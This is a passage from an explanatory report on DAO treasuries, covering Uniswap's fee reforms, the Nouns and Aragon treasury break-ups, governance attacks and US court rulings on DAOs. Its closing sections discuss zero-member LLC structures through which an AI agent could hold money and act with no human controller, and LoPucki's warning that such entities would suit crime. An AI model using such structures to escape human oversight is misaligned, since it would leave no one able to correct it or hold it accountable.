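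Uniswap Labs, meanwhile, charged a fee to people who traded through its website and kept the money. So for a while Uniswap earned money for the company's shareholders but not for the people who governed the exchange.

### UNIfication

In November 2025 Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation proposed a package called UNIfication. It passed on 25 December with over 125 million UNI in favour and 742 UNI (about $4,400) against. According to Coinspeaker, turnout was more than 20% of outstanding UNI, among the highest in Uniswap's history.

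The vote activated the fee switch in version 2 and in selected pools of version 3. A trader still pays $3 on a $1,000 trade in version 2, but liquidity providers now get $2.50 instead of the full $3. An automated mechanism uses the other 50 cents to buy UNI and burn it, which permanently destroys the tokens. Net income from Unichain, a blockchain that Labs built, also goes to buying and burning UNI, according to ForkLog's *Uniswap Community Approves Major Protocol Economic Reform*.

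The DAO also burned 100 million UNI from its treasury, then worth about $590 million, to stand in for the fees it could have collected since launch. The treasury's tokens weren't circulating, so burning them didn't change any holder's share of the circulating supply, although Coinspeaker described the burn as removing 16% of the supply from circulation. The burn assured holders that the DAO could never sell or give away those tokens. It was similar to a company cancelling shares it was allowed to issue but hadn't.

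Uniswap Labs also took over the Uniswap Foundation's responsibilities and agreed to stop charging fees on its website. In exchange, it can draw on a growth budget of 20 million UNI a year from the treasury. Labs had been a separate business that earned money from Uniswap's users, but it became in effect a contractor that the DAO pays in tokens.

The growth budget matters a good deal for whether burning does anything. Whale Alert's *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal* (2025) put trading fees at about $600 million a year. If the protocol took a sixth of that everywhere, as it does in version 2, it would have $100 million for buying UNI. At the price just after the vote, $5.92:

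$100,000,000 ÷ $5.92 ≈ 17 million UNI burned a year

The budget releases up to 20 million UNI. On these assumptions, the number of UNI in circulation would rise slightly, and holders would in effect be using the fees to offset what they pay Labs. The switch didn't cover every pool at first, which reduces the burn, but a lower price means each dollar of fees burns more UNI. At $4.86, the price on 23 November 2026, the two roughly balance.

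Critics had predicted a version of this. AMBCrypto described a widely shared argument that Uniswap would lose liquidity providers if it did nothing for them, and that if it paid them in UNI to stay, the new tokens would offset the fees collected. To limit the harm to liquidity providers, the proposal does include auctions in which traders bid for the right to swap for a short time without paying the protocol's fee.

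UNI's price fell by 18% between the vote and late November 2026. Ether fell by about 40% between late January and the same day, so UNI did better than the wider market. That fits the idea that buyers value a claim on fees, but many other things move a token's price, and much of the good news was already in the price because UNI had risen by more than 25% while the vote was open.

Uniswap uses the fees to buy and destroy UNI, so none of the money reaches the treasury. In February 2026, with the fee switch on, the treasury held $1.05 billion, 99.9% of it in UNI and practically none in stablecoins.

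### Treasuries made of their own tokens

Large DAO treasuries are mostly in the projects' own tokens, and Uniswap's is an extreme case. In early 2026, the trading firm Keyrock examined 25 large treasuries in a report published by DL News. Together they held $5.6 billion in February, about 80% of it in the DAOs' and projects' own tokens and 4.1%, or $230 million, in stablecoins. Eleven of the 25 had less than 1% in stablecoins. The total is lower than the $8 billion in *Concave is the New Linear*, but any such total depends on which treasuries it includes and on the day's prices. It should exclude Sky's $12 billion of collateral, because Sky owes nearly the same amount to holders of its stablecoins.

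These totals overstate what a DAO can spend. Suppose a DAO runs a business worth $500 million. There are 100 million tokens in circulation, so each is worth $5. The DAO has another 100 million in its treasury and reports a treasury of $500 million. Its programmers and servers cost $50 million a year, and its only way to pay them is to sell 10 million tokens at $5. The bills use up the money, and the business is still worth $500 million. Now 110 million tokens share that value:

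$500 million ÷ 110 million = $4.55 per token

The treasury has 90 million tokens left, worth $409 million. The DAO spent $50 million, but its treasury shrank by $91 million, even assuming it sold the tokens at full price. Next year it will have to sell 11 million tokens to pay the same bills.

The 100 million tokens in Uniswap's treasury were permission to sell shares in the business, not a separate asset, so they would be worth nothing if it failed. Uniswap could burn $590 million worth of tokens without becoming any less able to pay its bills.

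Baptiste Cota, who works at a firm that builds crypto investment products, told Keyrock that circular incentives discourage DAOs from selling some of their tokens for dollars while prices are high, because selling lowers the price and the people voting on the sale own the token. If a DAO doesn't sell, its treasury becomes more concentrated in its own token when the market rises, since that token tends to rise faster than its other assets. The average share of own tokens in the 25 treasuries rose from 66% to 75% by the middle of 2025 as the market rose, then fell to 60% after the market dropped. These averages count small treasuries as much as large ones. For more than half of the period Keyrock studied, treasuries were worth less than half of their earlier peak.

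Aave, a lending DAO, had reduced its own token to about 41% of its treasury and held a third of the treasury in dollar stablecoins. At $125 million, the treasury was about an eighth of the size of Uniswap's, but Aave could spend the roughly $41 million in stablecoins immediately.

Keyrock's most quoted finding is that 93% of DAO treasury wealth, or $5.2 billion, is idle. Most of that is the DAOs' own tokens, which have few ways of earning income from outside the DAO. If none of the assets that earn income are own tokens, then about two fifths of the treasuries' other assets already earn income.

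The report also estimates that moving from 8.2% to 30% in income-earning assets would raise the treasuries' yearly income from $6.6 million to $84.7 million. The first pair of numbers implies a yield of 1.4% and the second pair implies 5%, so most of the improvement comes from assuming a better rate:

30% × $5.6 billion × 1.4% ≈ $24 million

The report recommends vaults, lending and options trades, and a trading firm stands to gain if treasuries follow the advice. Whatever the merits of that advice, the treasuries' income of $6.6 million on $5.6 billion is only about 0.1% a year, so the DAOs can't fund themselves from returns and have to rely on customers or on selling tokens.

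### Who wanted the payouts

In 2025, Sky paid out more surplus dollars than it made, but in 2026 it kept nine tenths of its surplus. Uniswap has kept none of its fee income in the treasury. It invests in growth by handing out tokens, which dilutes its holders, and then uses the fees to offset the dilution.

Token holders pushed for payouts. A governance token that carries only votes is hard to value, and DL News reported that investors have shown little interest in running DAOs, where votes often fail to reach a quorum, and care more about the price. Several DAOs took up buybacks in 2025 to support tokens that were doing badly, and Sky's voters kept theirs despite warnings about the buffer. In April 2026, Sky announced the best quarter in its history, and its token then fell by 2.4%. DL News' *DeFi lender Sky hits $124m revenue record. Yet token holders aren't impressed* (2026) suggested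 the lack of buybacks as one reason.

Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation wrote the Uniswap proposal. Labs' staff and investors had received about 40% of all UNI when the token launched, so they stood to gain from a higher price like any other holder. Labs gave up its website fees to try to raise the price.

Stablecoin Development Corporation, a listed company that used to make pharmaceuticals, recently bought 2.06 billion SKY, close to 9% of the total. Four Pillars calculated that this equals about 30% of the votes in a typical Sky poll, enough to decide a close one. The Sky Frontier Foundation supplied much of the company's SKY. The company's shareholders own it for its SKY, so they will presumably want the buybacks to resume at some point.

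Customers, by contrast, gave Sky a reason to save. Institutions considering putting large sums into USDS wanted a larger buffer first, and Sky needed their trust because they could take their money elsewhere. The Foundation gave their scrutiny as a reason for the change in policy.

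## Nouns and Aragon: treasuries that token holders broke up

SKY and UNI holders voted themselves a share of the income while the business carried on. Token holders can also close a DAO and divide its assets. They have the most reason to do so when a token sells for less than its share of the treasury, because buyers then pay less for the token than they would receive when the treasury is divided.

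### Buying a treasury at a discount

Suppose a DAO has $100 million in ether and stablecoins and has issued 1 million tokens. Each token's share, or book value, is $100, but the tokens trade at $60. If every holder votes, a buyer needs 500,001 tokens to pass a proposal that closes the DAO and pays everyone their share. The buyer spends $30 million on those tokens and receives $50 million when the DAO closes, a gain of $20 million.

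But buying half the tokens would push up the price. If the buyer paid $80 on average, the gain would fall to $10 million, and at $100 it would disappear.

The buyer probably doesn't need half the tokens. If only 5% of tokens vote, which is typical, the buyer needs 50,001 tokens to outvote the other 50,000. Those tokens cost $3 million and pay out $5 million. The other holders would collect the remaining $38 million of the gain without doing anything, so the buyer has a reason to buy as many tokens as possible before starting a campaign. Because those holders gain too, some of them may vote for the payout.

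A thief could use the same 50,001 votes to send the whole $100 million to one address.

*Economic DAO Governance* (2024) describes a formal auction for control, in which a bidder opens just above the market price and others can bid higher. Since each token would bring $100 in a liquidation, the winning bid should be close to $100, and most of the gain should go to existing holders. The paper considers liquidation the best outcome when a DAO is spending its money on foolish projects, but warns that a discount can have contradictory causes. Buyers may expect managers to waste the money, or they may doubt that holders will ever receive it.

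*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) compared the treasuries of 26 DAOs with the value of the tokens delegated for voting in each. The treasury was fairly often worth more, but rarely when the DAO's own tokens were excluded. Those tokens are worth little in a liquidation, so Uniswap's treasury, which is mostly its own tokens, would be a much poorer target than one that holds ether or dollars.

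### The Nouns fork

Nouns are cartoon characters sold as NFTs, which are one-of-a-kind tokens. Since 2021 a contract has auctioned one new Noun each day. The winning bid goes into a shared treasury, and the winner gets a vote on how to spend it. The bids are capital from new members rather than earned income, so the treasury depends on people continuing to join.

By September 2023 the treasury had 30,620 ether, worth about $50 million. Members had spent millions of dollars on projects to promote the brand, and some members thought this was too much. Nouns had also come to sell for less than their share of the treasury.

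Under a new rule, if holders of 20% of the Nouns called for a "fork", their portion of the ether would move to a new DAO, where they could "rage quit" by exchanging each Noun for its share. The 2016 DAO also let dissenters leave with their money, but there a single member could start a split.

A week before the fork, holders of 25% of the Nouns had signed up to leave, according to CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023). When the fork took effect on 15 September, holders of 472 of the 846 Nouns (56%) left with 16,757 ether, worth $27.3 million, by Coinlive's count.

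Few of those who left wanted to run another DAO. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reported that the new treasury fell from 16,750 ether to 7,700 in three days. Holders who left received 35.5 ether for each Noun. Nouns had sold for less than 30 ether in mid-August, so a holder who had bought one at that time made at least 5.5 ether, or about $9,000, in a month.

Large holders accounted for much of the exit. Five people redeemed 152 Nouns, according to The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork*. A member known as Toady Hawk, who stayed, said two thirds of the original holders had stayed too. But each member's share of the treasury depended on how many Nouns they held, so a minority of members could take more than half of the money.

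In a second fork, holders of 62 Nouns took another 2,035 ether, about a fifth of what remained. By then, the first fork's wallet held less than 1,000 ether, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again*.

Some members then suggested destroying money to stop traders from coming for it. Under a proposal listed on Goverland, a contract would burn any ether in excess of the number of Nouns in members' hands multiplied by their average recent auction price. Its worked example, which used figures close to the real ones, started with a treasury of 2,857 ether. If members had 200 Nouns and the average price was 10 ether, the contract would burn 857 ether:

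2,857 − (200 × 10) = 857

Each Noun's share would have dropped from about 14.3 ether to 10, its price at auction, so a trader would have gained nothing by buying one to redeem it. The rule would also have pushed members to spend the treasury before the contract could burn it.

In the spring of 2026 the auctions stopped attracting buyers. Nouns DAO's *Resume the Proliferation* (2026), a proposal from 16 May, reported more than two weeks without a sale and therefore without revenue. It proposed cutting the minimum bid to zero, because some ether is better than none. But when a DAO's members can leave with a share of its treasury, a very cheap sale gives the buyer a claim on the other members' money. The proposal failed for lack of a quorum. Two weeks later, with unsold Nouns piling up in the treasury, another proposal failed for the same reason.

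In late August the DAO still had 484,743 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, sitting idle, along with ether it had already staked. Nouns DAO's *Nouns Treasury* (2026) proposed moving 300,000 USDC into another stablecoin that would earn about $15,450 a year. That income is small for a DAO that had $50 million three years earlier, and it would have to cover the costs of the DAO's legal wrapper and any new projects.

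### The fight over Aragon's treasury

Aragon makes software for running DAOs. In 2017 it raised 275,000 ether, then worth about $25 million, by selling a governance token called ANT. A Swiss non-profit, the Aragon Association, held the money. By 2023 the treasury was worth about $200 million because ether had risen so much, but the price of ANT hadn't kept up.

ANT holders voted in June 2022 to take control of the treasury through a new DAO. The association missed deadlines in November and February. In May 2023 it sent the DAO $300,000 in stablecoins, less than 0.2% of the treasury, and banned several people from its chat server, including an analyst from Arca, a crypto hedge fund that had bought ANT.

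The Aragon Association accused Arca and a group it called "Risk Free Value Raiders" of a "51% attack". It said the group had stockpiled ANT for months and then registered enough of it to win votes in the new DAO. Some of the group's members had just helped to dissolve another DAO, Rook, and cash out half of its treasury. The association said it had a duty under Swiss law to spend the money on its mission of building tools for decentralized organizations. It argued that ANT gave holders a part in governance and was never a financial investment. It kept the rest of the treasury and offered to send the DAO money for grants to programmers.

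Arca's *Aragon Open Letter* replied that holders were only asking about a decision they had already won. The analyst had been on the server since 2022, and Arca thought it shouldn't matter when somebody bought their tokens. Arca wanted buybacks to raise the token's price to its book value. It said it didn't want to dissolve Aragon, which it thought could keep building software at the same time.

Arca had the better argument about the vote. Aragon had sold a token that carried votes and held a vote on the treasury, but when people bought the token expecting to use it, Aragon treated them as attackers. DL News reported that the association later apologized for the bans. Still, its fear for the treasury was reasonable, because a buyback large enough to close the gap would have used up much of the money, even without a formal dissolution.

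One of Aragon's founders proposed a $30 million buyback, and members of the DAO threatened to sue. In November 2023 the association gave in, at least on the money. The Aragon Association's *A New Chapter for the Aragon Project* announced that it would dissolve itself and let holders exchange ANT for ether at a fixed rate for a year. It set aside 86,343 ether, 87% of the treasury apart from its own tokens, which was enough to redeem every token in circulation:

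86,343 ether ÷ 0.0025376 ether per ANT ≈ 34 million ANT

The Defiant's *Aragon Association Dissolves and Returns $115M to ANT Holders* valued each token's ether at $4.56. At that rate the total was about $155 million, so the $115 million in the headline looks like a mistake. ANT was trading at $4.60 after the announcement, no longer at a discount to that ether.

The association kept $11 million for outstanding obligations and legal risks, and the remaining funds went to a new organization that would continue work on the software. That organization would also receive any ether that holders didn't claim. ANT holders had no vote on this. The association said a public vote would have encouraged speculation and market manipulation and so created regulatory risks.

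The statement also admitted that the attempt to hand over the treasury had been "rushed". After Aragon had spent years changing products, the people who used or built the software held too little ANT, and the votes had ended up with people more interested in the treasury.

### Hostile votes and how DAOs guard against them

Arca wanted every holder to gain, but some buyers use their votes to steal. The stablecoin project Beanstalk lost the most in such an attack, in April 2022. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction, used it to get two thirds of the votes, and passed a proposal that took effect immediately. Feichtinger and colleagues estimate the damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

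A delay between proposing and voting prevents that kind of attack, because the borrower has to repay the loan before voting starts. The timelock's wait before execution helps only if somebody reads the proposal in time. *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in August 2026, staff at the crypto exchange Binance, who were outside the DAO, happened to spot a proposal that threatened its $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before the proposal could take effect.

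Other DAOs give a few people a veto. ENS, which sells blockchain names ending in .eth, has an elected Security Council whose only power under ENS's rules is to cancel proposals during the waiting period. The council can stop a majority of token holders from spending money by repeatedly cancelling their proposals. Nick Johnson, who founded ENS and runs the company that develops it, was a candidate for the council in 2026.

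Locking is a third defence. Curve, an exchange, gives more votes to holders who lock up their tokens for longer, which makes a quick raid unattractive. In 2023 an attacker of Indexed Finance, a small DAO, bought tokens, made a proposal, voted for it and sold the tokens within about ten hours. With a lock, the attacker would have had to keep tokens whose price the theft was likely to destroy. Locking also gives long-term holders more power than newcomers with the same number of tokens, and they may use it to protect their privileges. When the exchange Balancer decided to stop paying its locked holders in April 2026, it planned $500,000 in compensation for them. The next month its members voted to return to one vote per token.

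### The closures of 2025 and 2026

Some DAOs have closed because their leaders found voting too slow. In June 2025 Yuga Labs, a digital collectibles company, moved to dissolve the ApeCoin DAO and transfer about $168 million to ApeCo, which Yuga runs. Yuga's co-founder called the DAO "sluggish, noisy and often unserious." The same month Jupiter, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, suspended voting for the rest of the year, citing a breakdown in trust. *ENS Proposal Signals Retreat from DAO Governance Model* (Castro, 2026) describes both decisions as part of a wider move towards control by boards and founders.

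ENS token holders gave up some of their control over the treasury. A delegate argued in June 2026 that token votes are good at looking after the technology but very bad at running an organization. The first plan would have put most of the treasury under a foundation with a five-person board. Critics called it a "governance attack", and some alleged that Johnson controlled 47% of the delegated votes. The version that passed in August was narrower. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that the DAO keeps its holdings of its own token and that token holders can appoint and remove the foundation's directors. The DAO also keeps a separate wallet with about $16 million in ether and stablecoins. Token holders are now more like shareholders of an ordinary company, who choose the board and leave most of the spending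 to it.

Across, which moves tokens between blockchains, went further and decided to become a company. In March 2026 its developers proposed that holders swap each token for a share in a US corporation or sell it for stablecoins, because the developers wanted to be able to sign enforceable contracts with customers. The token doubled in price on the news, DL News reported, so buyers evidently preferred a company too. The proposal passed, but by August Across still hadn't started exchanging tokens.

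Others ran short of money. Balancer never recovered from a theft of about $130 million in November 2025. In April 2026 its members approved, with 54.5% in favour, a plan that included a buyback at book value for holders who wanted to leave, capped at 35% of the treasury. The buyback was due to open about a year later, but in September the head of Balancer's development company proposed closing the exchange and distributing the whole treasury, as Harrison (2026) reported in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*. Aura, a project built on Balancer, had proposed its own closure in March because it cost more to run than it brought in.

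The worst case is Abracadabra, which issued a stablecoin called Magic Internet Money. In October 2026 it approved a wind-down with only two voters. The treasury cast 296 million votes with its own tokens, and the proposal's author cast 100 million, having bought nearly all of those tokens largely with treasury money. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) also reports that the proposal cut the quorum to 300 million tokens, worth $26,000.

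The old quorum of 3 billion was unworkable because only about 1 billion tokens still existed, and the former team members who could have changed it weren't responding. But the voting website still showed the proposal as rejected, the stablecoin's holders stood to receive about four cents on the dollar, and nobody had explained why almost $9 million left the project in June and July. Whoever controlled the treasury's wallet could in effect approve their own plan.

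### Owners who can leave

A treasury governed by token votes has owners, who can act together to take the money out. Holders of a fifth of the Nouns were enough to start an exit. Although the Aragon association held the keys and refused to hand over control, pressure led it to pay out most of what it had. But as ApeCoin and Abracadabra show, a small holder's claim is worth little when somebody else controls the vote or the wallet.

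This limits how much a DAO can save. Its treasury can grow safely as long as buyers value a token at more than its share of the treasury, usually because they expect the DAO to do something better with the money than they could. Once they stop expecting that, the savings attract raiders. A fund meant to accumulate indefinitely would need to remove everyone's power to pay it out, and its members would then have no way to correct a mistake.

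Indexed Finance came close to doing this. After the first attack failed, its members proposed permanently locking the remaining assets in a contract that nobody controlled. The next day, a second attacker, who had bought enough tokens to win a vote, proposed taking the treasury. The members' proposal would take effect first, so it was the only way left to stop the theft. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, nobody wanted the assets locked, including the attacker, who accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. The members then gave control of the treasury to a wallet shared by former contributors.

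## How the law treats property without an owner

If Indexed Finance's members had locked their assets in a contract that nobody controlled, a court would have struggled to decide who owned the assets. American judges have faced versions of this problem since 2022, and have mostly looked for the people behind the software. A regulator has won a fine against an unregistered DAO, and large investors who help run a DAO may have to pay its debts. In the one exception, a federal appeals court ruled that nobody can own some of the contracts of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where crypto came from.

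### Ooki DAO: a defendant that never appeared

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran software on Ethereum that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company had administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading or move users' deposits. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The business carried on as before, and its fees went into the DAO's treasury. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders expected the handover to put the business out of regulators' reach.

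The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO itself in September 2022. The law it enforces applies to any "person", a term defined to include associations. In the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a category that also covers clubs and societies that have never registered. He had already concluded that its token holders controlled the keys and, through them, the trading software. Outside groups, including two crypto investment firms, filed briefs arguing that a DAO didn't fit the definition.

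Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO. Anyone who came to court to defend it risked identifying themselves as a member and becoming personally liable, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, with a penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations:

3 × $214,514 = $643,542

The judgment also permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC (McGinley, 2023, *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*). A default judgment is weak precedent, because no defendant contests the plaintiff's facts and the judge takes them as true. But the founders had already admitted in a settlement that the platform was unlawful, so a defence would have had to rest on what a DAO is. Orrick had rejected that argument when the outside groups made it.

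### Lido: when investors become partners

An association can owe a fine that its members are not liable for, but in a partnership each general partner is liable for everything the partnership owes.

Lido pools people's ether and stakes it for them. It keeps 5% of the rewards, pays 5% to the operators who run the computers and passes on the other 90%. According to the complaint against it, Lido had more than $30 billion staked and made about $50 million a year, which implies a yield of a little over 3%:

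$30 billion × 3.3% × 5% ≈ $50 million

Holders of Lido's governance token, LDO, vote to choose its operators. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in the spring of 2023, sold them at a loss in June and sued that December. He argued that LDO was a security that Lido should have registered, and he wants to represent everyone else who has bought it since December 2022.

One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another in the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. The DAO didn't respond to the complaint. The court let Samuels notify it another way, and his side posted the *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on Lido's discussion forum. A company called Dolphin CL then appeared in the case to argue that Lido was only a set of programs that anyone could copy, so there was nobody to sue.

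In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024), a federal judge in California, rejected that defence. According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people. Dolphin replied that Lido couldn't have employees because it wasn't a legal entity. Chhabria called this argument circular.

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they mean to. Lido's investors objected that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that partners can agree to change this default rule, even without writing anything down, and that the founders had evidently set Lido up so that people could join by buying tokens. The investors also pointed out that nobody had agreed to share profits, but California treats profit sharing as evidence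 of a partnership, not a requirement for one.

Four investment firms were defendants, and Chhabria let the claims against three of them go ahead:

| Firm | Alleged purchase | Alleged part in running Lido | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO | Guided its development | Stays in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of LDO | Said it would take part in governance | Stays in the case |
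| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, then more | Voted to have Lido sell it more LDO | Stays in, "a closer call" |
| Robot Ventures | A share of 30 million LDO | None | Dismissed |

The court dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged only that it had bought tokens. On this reasoning, holding tokens carries less legal risk than voting with them, which gives large holders a reason not to vote. Turnout is already low, so their absence makes DAOs easier to capture.

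Chhabria was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the allegations were true. Samuels still had to prove them. The case stayed in court in September 2025, when the court ruled that the defence had waived any right to arbitration by litigating for months before asking for it, according to *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025). In a 2023 ruling similar to *Lido*, another federal court in California let a negligence claim proceed against alleged partners in Ooki DAO, which the plaintiffs had sued under its earlier name, bZx DAO.

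### Tornado Cash: contracts that nobody can own

Lido and Ooki had people making decisions. The central contracts of Tornado Cash have nobody who can decide anything about them.

Tornado Cash is a mixer. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool and receives a password. Later, anyone with the password can withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If only one person uses the pool, the link between the deposit and withdrawal addresses is obvious, but if thousands do, it is very hard to trace. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers finding out. North Korean hackers used the same pools to launder stolen crypto.

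The developers could originally change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public "ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts immutable. A DAO with its own token, TORN, later began managing optional features, but it has no control over the pools.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them.

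In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) relied on the ordinary meaning of "property" as something a person can own, and reasoned that owners can typically keep other people out. After 2020 nobody could stop anyone from using the Tornado Cash pools, so he concluded that nobody could own them.

The Treasury's regulations count "contracts of any nature" as property, but a contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable smart contract has no operator to be the second party. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it. He also rejected the Treasury's argument that the pools were services, because a service involves human effort and the pools were a tool that people used.

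The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash earned money from the pools, much as a patent holder earns money from a patent. Some TORN holders received fees, but through a separate contract that people could change. Willett found no evidence that Tornado Cash itself profited from the immutable contracts.

The ruling is narrow, and it binds courts only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Willett left open whether Tornado Cash is an entity that can have interests, and he invited Congress to update the law. He also treated changeable contracts differently, because their developers could disconnect them. This reasoning doesn't help a DAO treasury that token holders can direct, and it probably doesn't help an upgradeable contract that nobody has ever upgraded.

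Willett's opinion also concerned the code more than the money. A depositor with a password can withdraw 100 ether and keep other people from withdrawing it, which looks a lot like ownership. The case didn't involve a pool of money with no depositor and no password, which would be harder to decide.

### The developers on trial

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, but the law has been harsher on the people who wrote the software. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He appealed.

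U.S. prosecutors accused Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of helping to launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but couldn't agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. The conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group.

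Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. His lawyers argued that his work on software that never took custody of users' money was lawful, while prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Failla had not ruled by late August 2026, when she moved the retrial on the two unresolved charges to 26 April 2027. Those charges carry a maximum sentence of 40 years, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

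The appeals court's ruling doesn't protect Storm, because it concerned what the Treasury may block, whereas he is on trial for what he did. Giving up control of a contract doesn't undo writing it, promoting it or running services around it. Anyone who releases an AI agent with its own money would face the same problem.

### Legal wrappers

A DAO can avoid being treated as a general partnership by registering as another kind of legal entity. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, argues for doing this because a person who buys tokens in an unregistered DAO could face unlimited liability for its old debts. Registering also lets a DAO rent an office, sign contracts and open a bank account.

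Since July 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as a type of limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, aren't personally liable for its debts. The members can share the profits, and smart contracts can take part in managing the company. But the law requires those contracts to be upgradeable, which rules out immutable ones. The original act also dissolved any such company that went a year without approving a proposal or taking an action.

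In 2024 Wyoming created a legal form called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It must have at least 100 members and a shared nonprofit purpose. It can own property, go to court in its own name and run a profitable business, but the profits have to serve the purpose. It can't pay dividends, but it can pay members a reasonable amount for their work, which may include voting.

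Uniswap's legal entity in Wyoming is a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). Burning UNI, Uniswap's token, benefits holders without paying them, so it is easier to reconcile with a ban on dividends than distributing dollars would be. A court may eventually have to decide whether a DUNA that spends most of its income on raising its token's price is pursuing a nonprofit purpose.

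The money of a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) belongs to the association, and no member can claim a share of the income, so a DUNA is closer to ownerless capital than an ordinary company is. But its members still direct the money, and an AI agent would need to find 100 members to form one.

Under a 2017 Cayman Islands law, a foundation company can stop having members as long as it has a supervisor, who checks that the directors follow its constitution. It also needs a licensed local secretary. The constitution can name a purpose in place of beneficiaries, and beneficiaries have no power over the company unless the constitution grants it. Lawyers often call these foundations "ownerless", and many DAOs, including ENS, use one. They have no shareholders, but their directors control the bank account and owe duties that a court can enforce. Token holders may have little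 say unless the constitution gives them one, which is why the right to appoint and remove directors mattered in the ENS vote.

### A company run by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that an American company could do without directors too. He introduced the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015).

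Suppose Ana, the programmer with the library fund, wants her AI agent to have a company. She would proceed as follows:

1. She registers an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private document that sets out how the company makes decisions. It provides that the company will do whatever the agent's software decides.
3. She transfers the $100,000 to the company.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

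The company is still a legal person. It can own the money, sign a lease and sue a customer who doesn't pay. Its operating agreement ties its decisions to the software, so the agent can act through the company even though the law hasn't recognized the agent itself as a person.

The last step is doubtful because under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that most of the act's rules are defaults. The 2006 version lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day limit isn't on the list. If the limit is a default, Ana's agreement can provide that the company continues without members.

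Bayern also proposed a fallback in which Ana would set up two companies, make each the only member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Neither company would ever be without a member, so the 90-day limit wouldn't apply.

Under the strict definition, the $100,000 in such a company has an owner, because a legal entity can claim and spend it. But no human owns the company, directly or through other entities, so its money is the closest thing in ordinary business law to capital that belongs to an AI.

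### LoPucki's warning and the replies

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and was alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because software has nothing to lose comparable to the freedom a human criminal risks. A company would give the software an identity, so it could open accounts and hire people who didn't know they were working for a program.

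LoPucki didn't think governments could easily prevent this. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another, and states compete for registration fees, so a ban in one place would mostly send business elsewhere.

LoPucki's point about secrecy looked weaker after Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report who owns or controls them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so his description fits them again.

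Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued against Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts wouldn't read LLC statutes as permitting a permanently memberless company. The more natural reading is that legislatures allowed a gap to give heirs time to take over or close the business after a sole owner dies. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd to enforce one for a company with no members.

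Other company laws rule this out more plainly. British companies and Delaware corporations must have at least one human director, but a Delaware LLC doesn't need a human manager. An LLC must file reports and keep a registered agent to receive legal papers, and a state can dissolve one that doesn't, but software could file the reports and pay someone to act as the agent.

Scherer's prediction of what a judge would do is probably better. But a company doesn't need a court's approval to operate, and a judge would consider the question only after somebody had noticed the company and sued. LoPucki is concerned with the period before that. Ana also wouldn't have to resign, because she could legally remain a member without ever looking at the accounts.

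### Assets nobody claims

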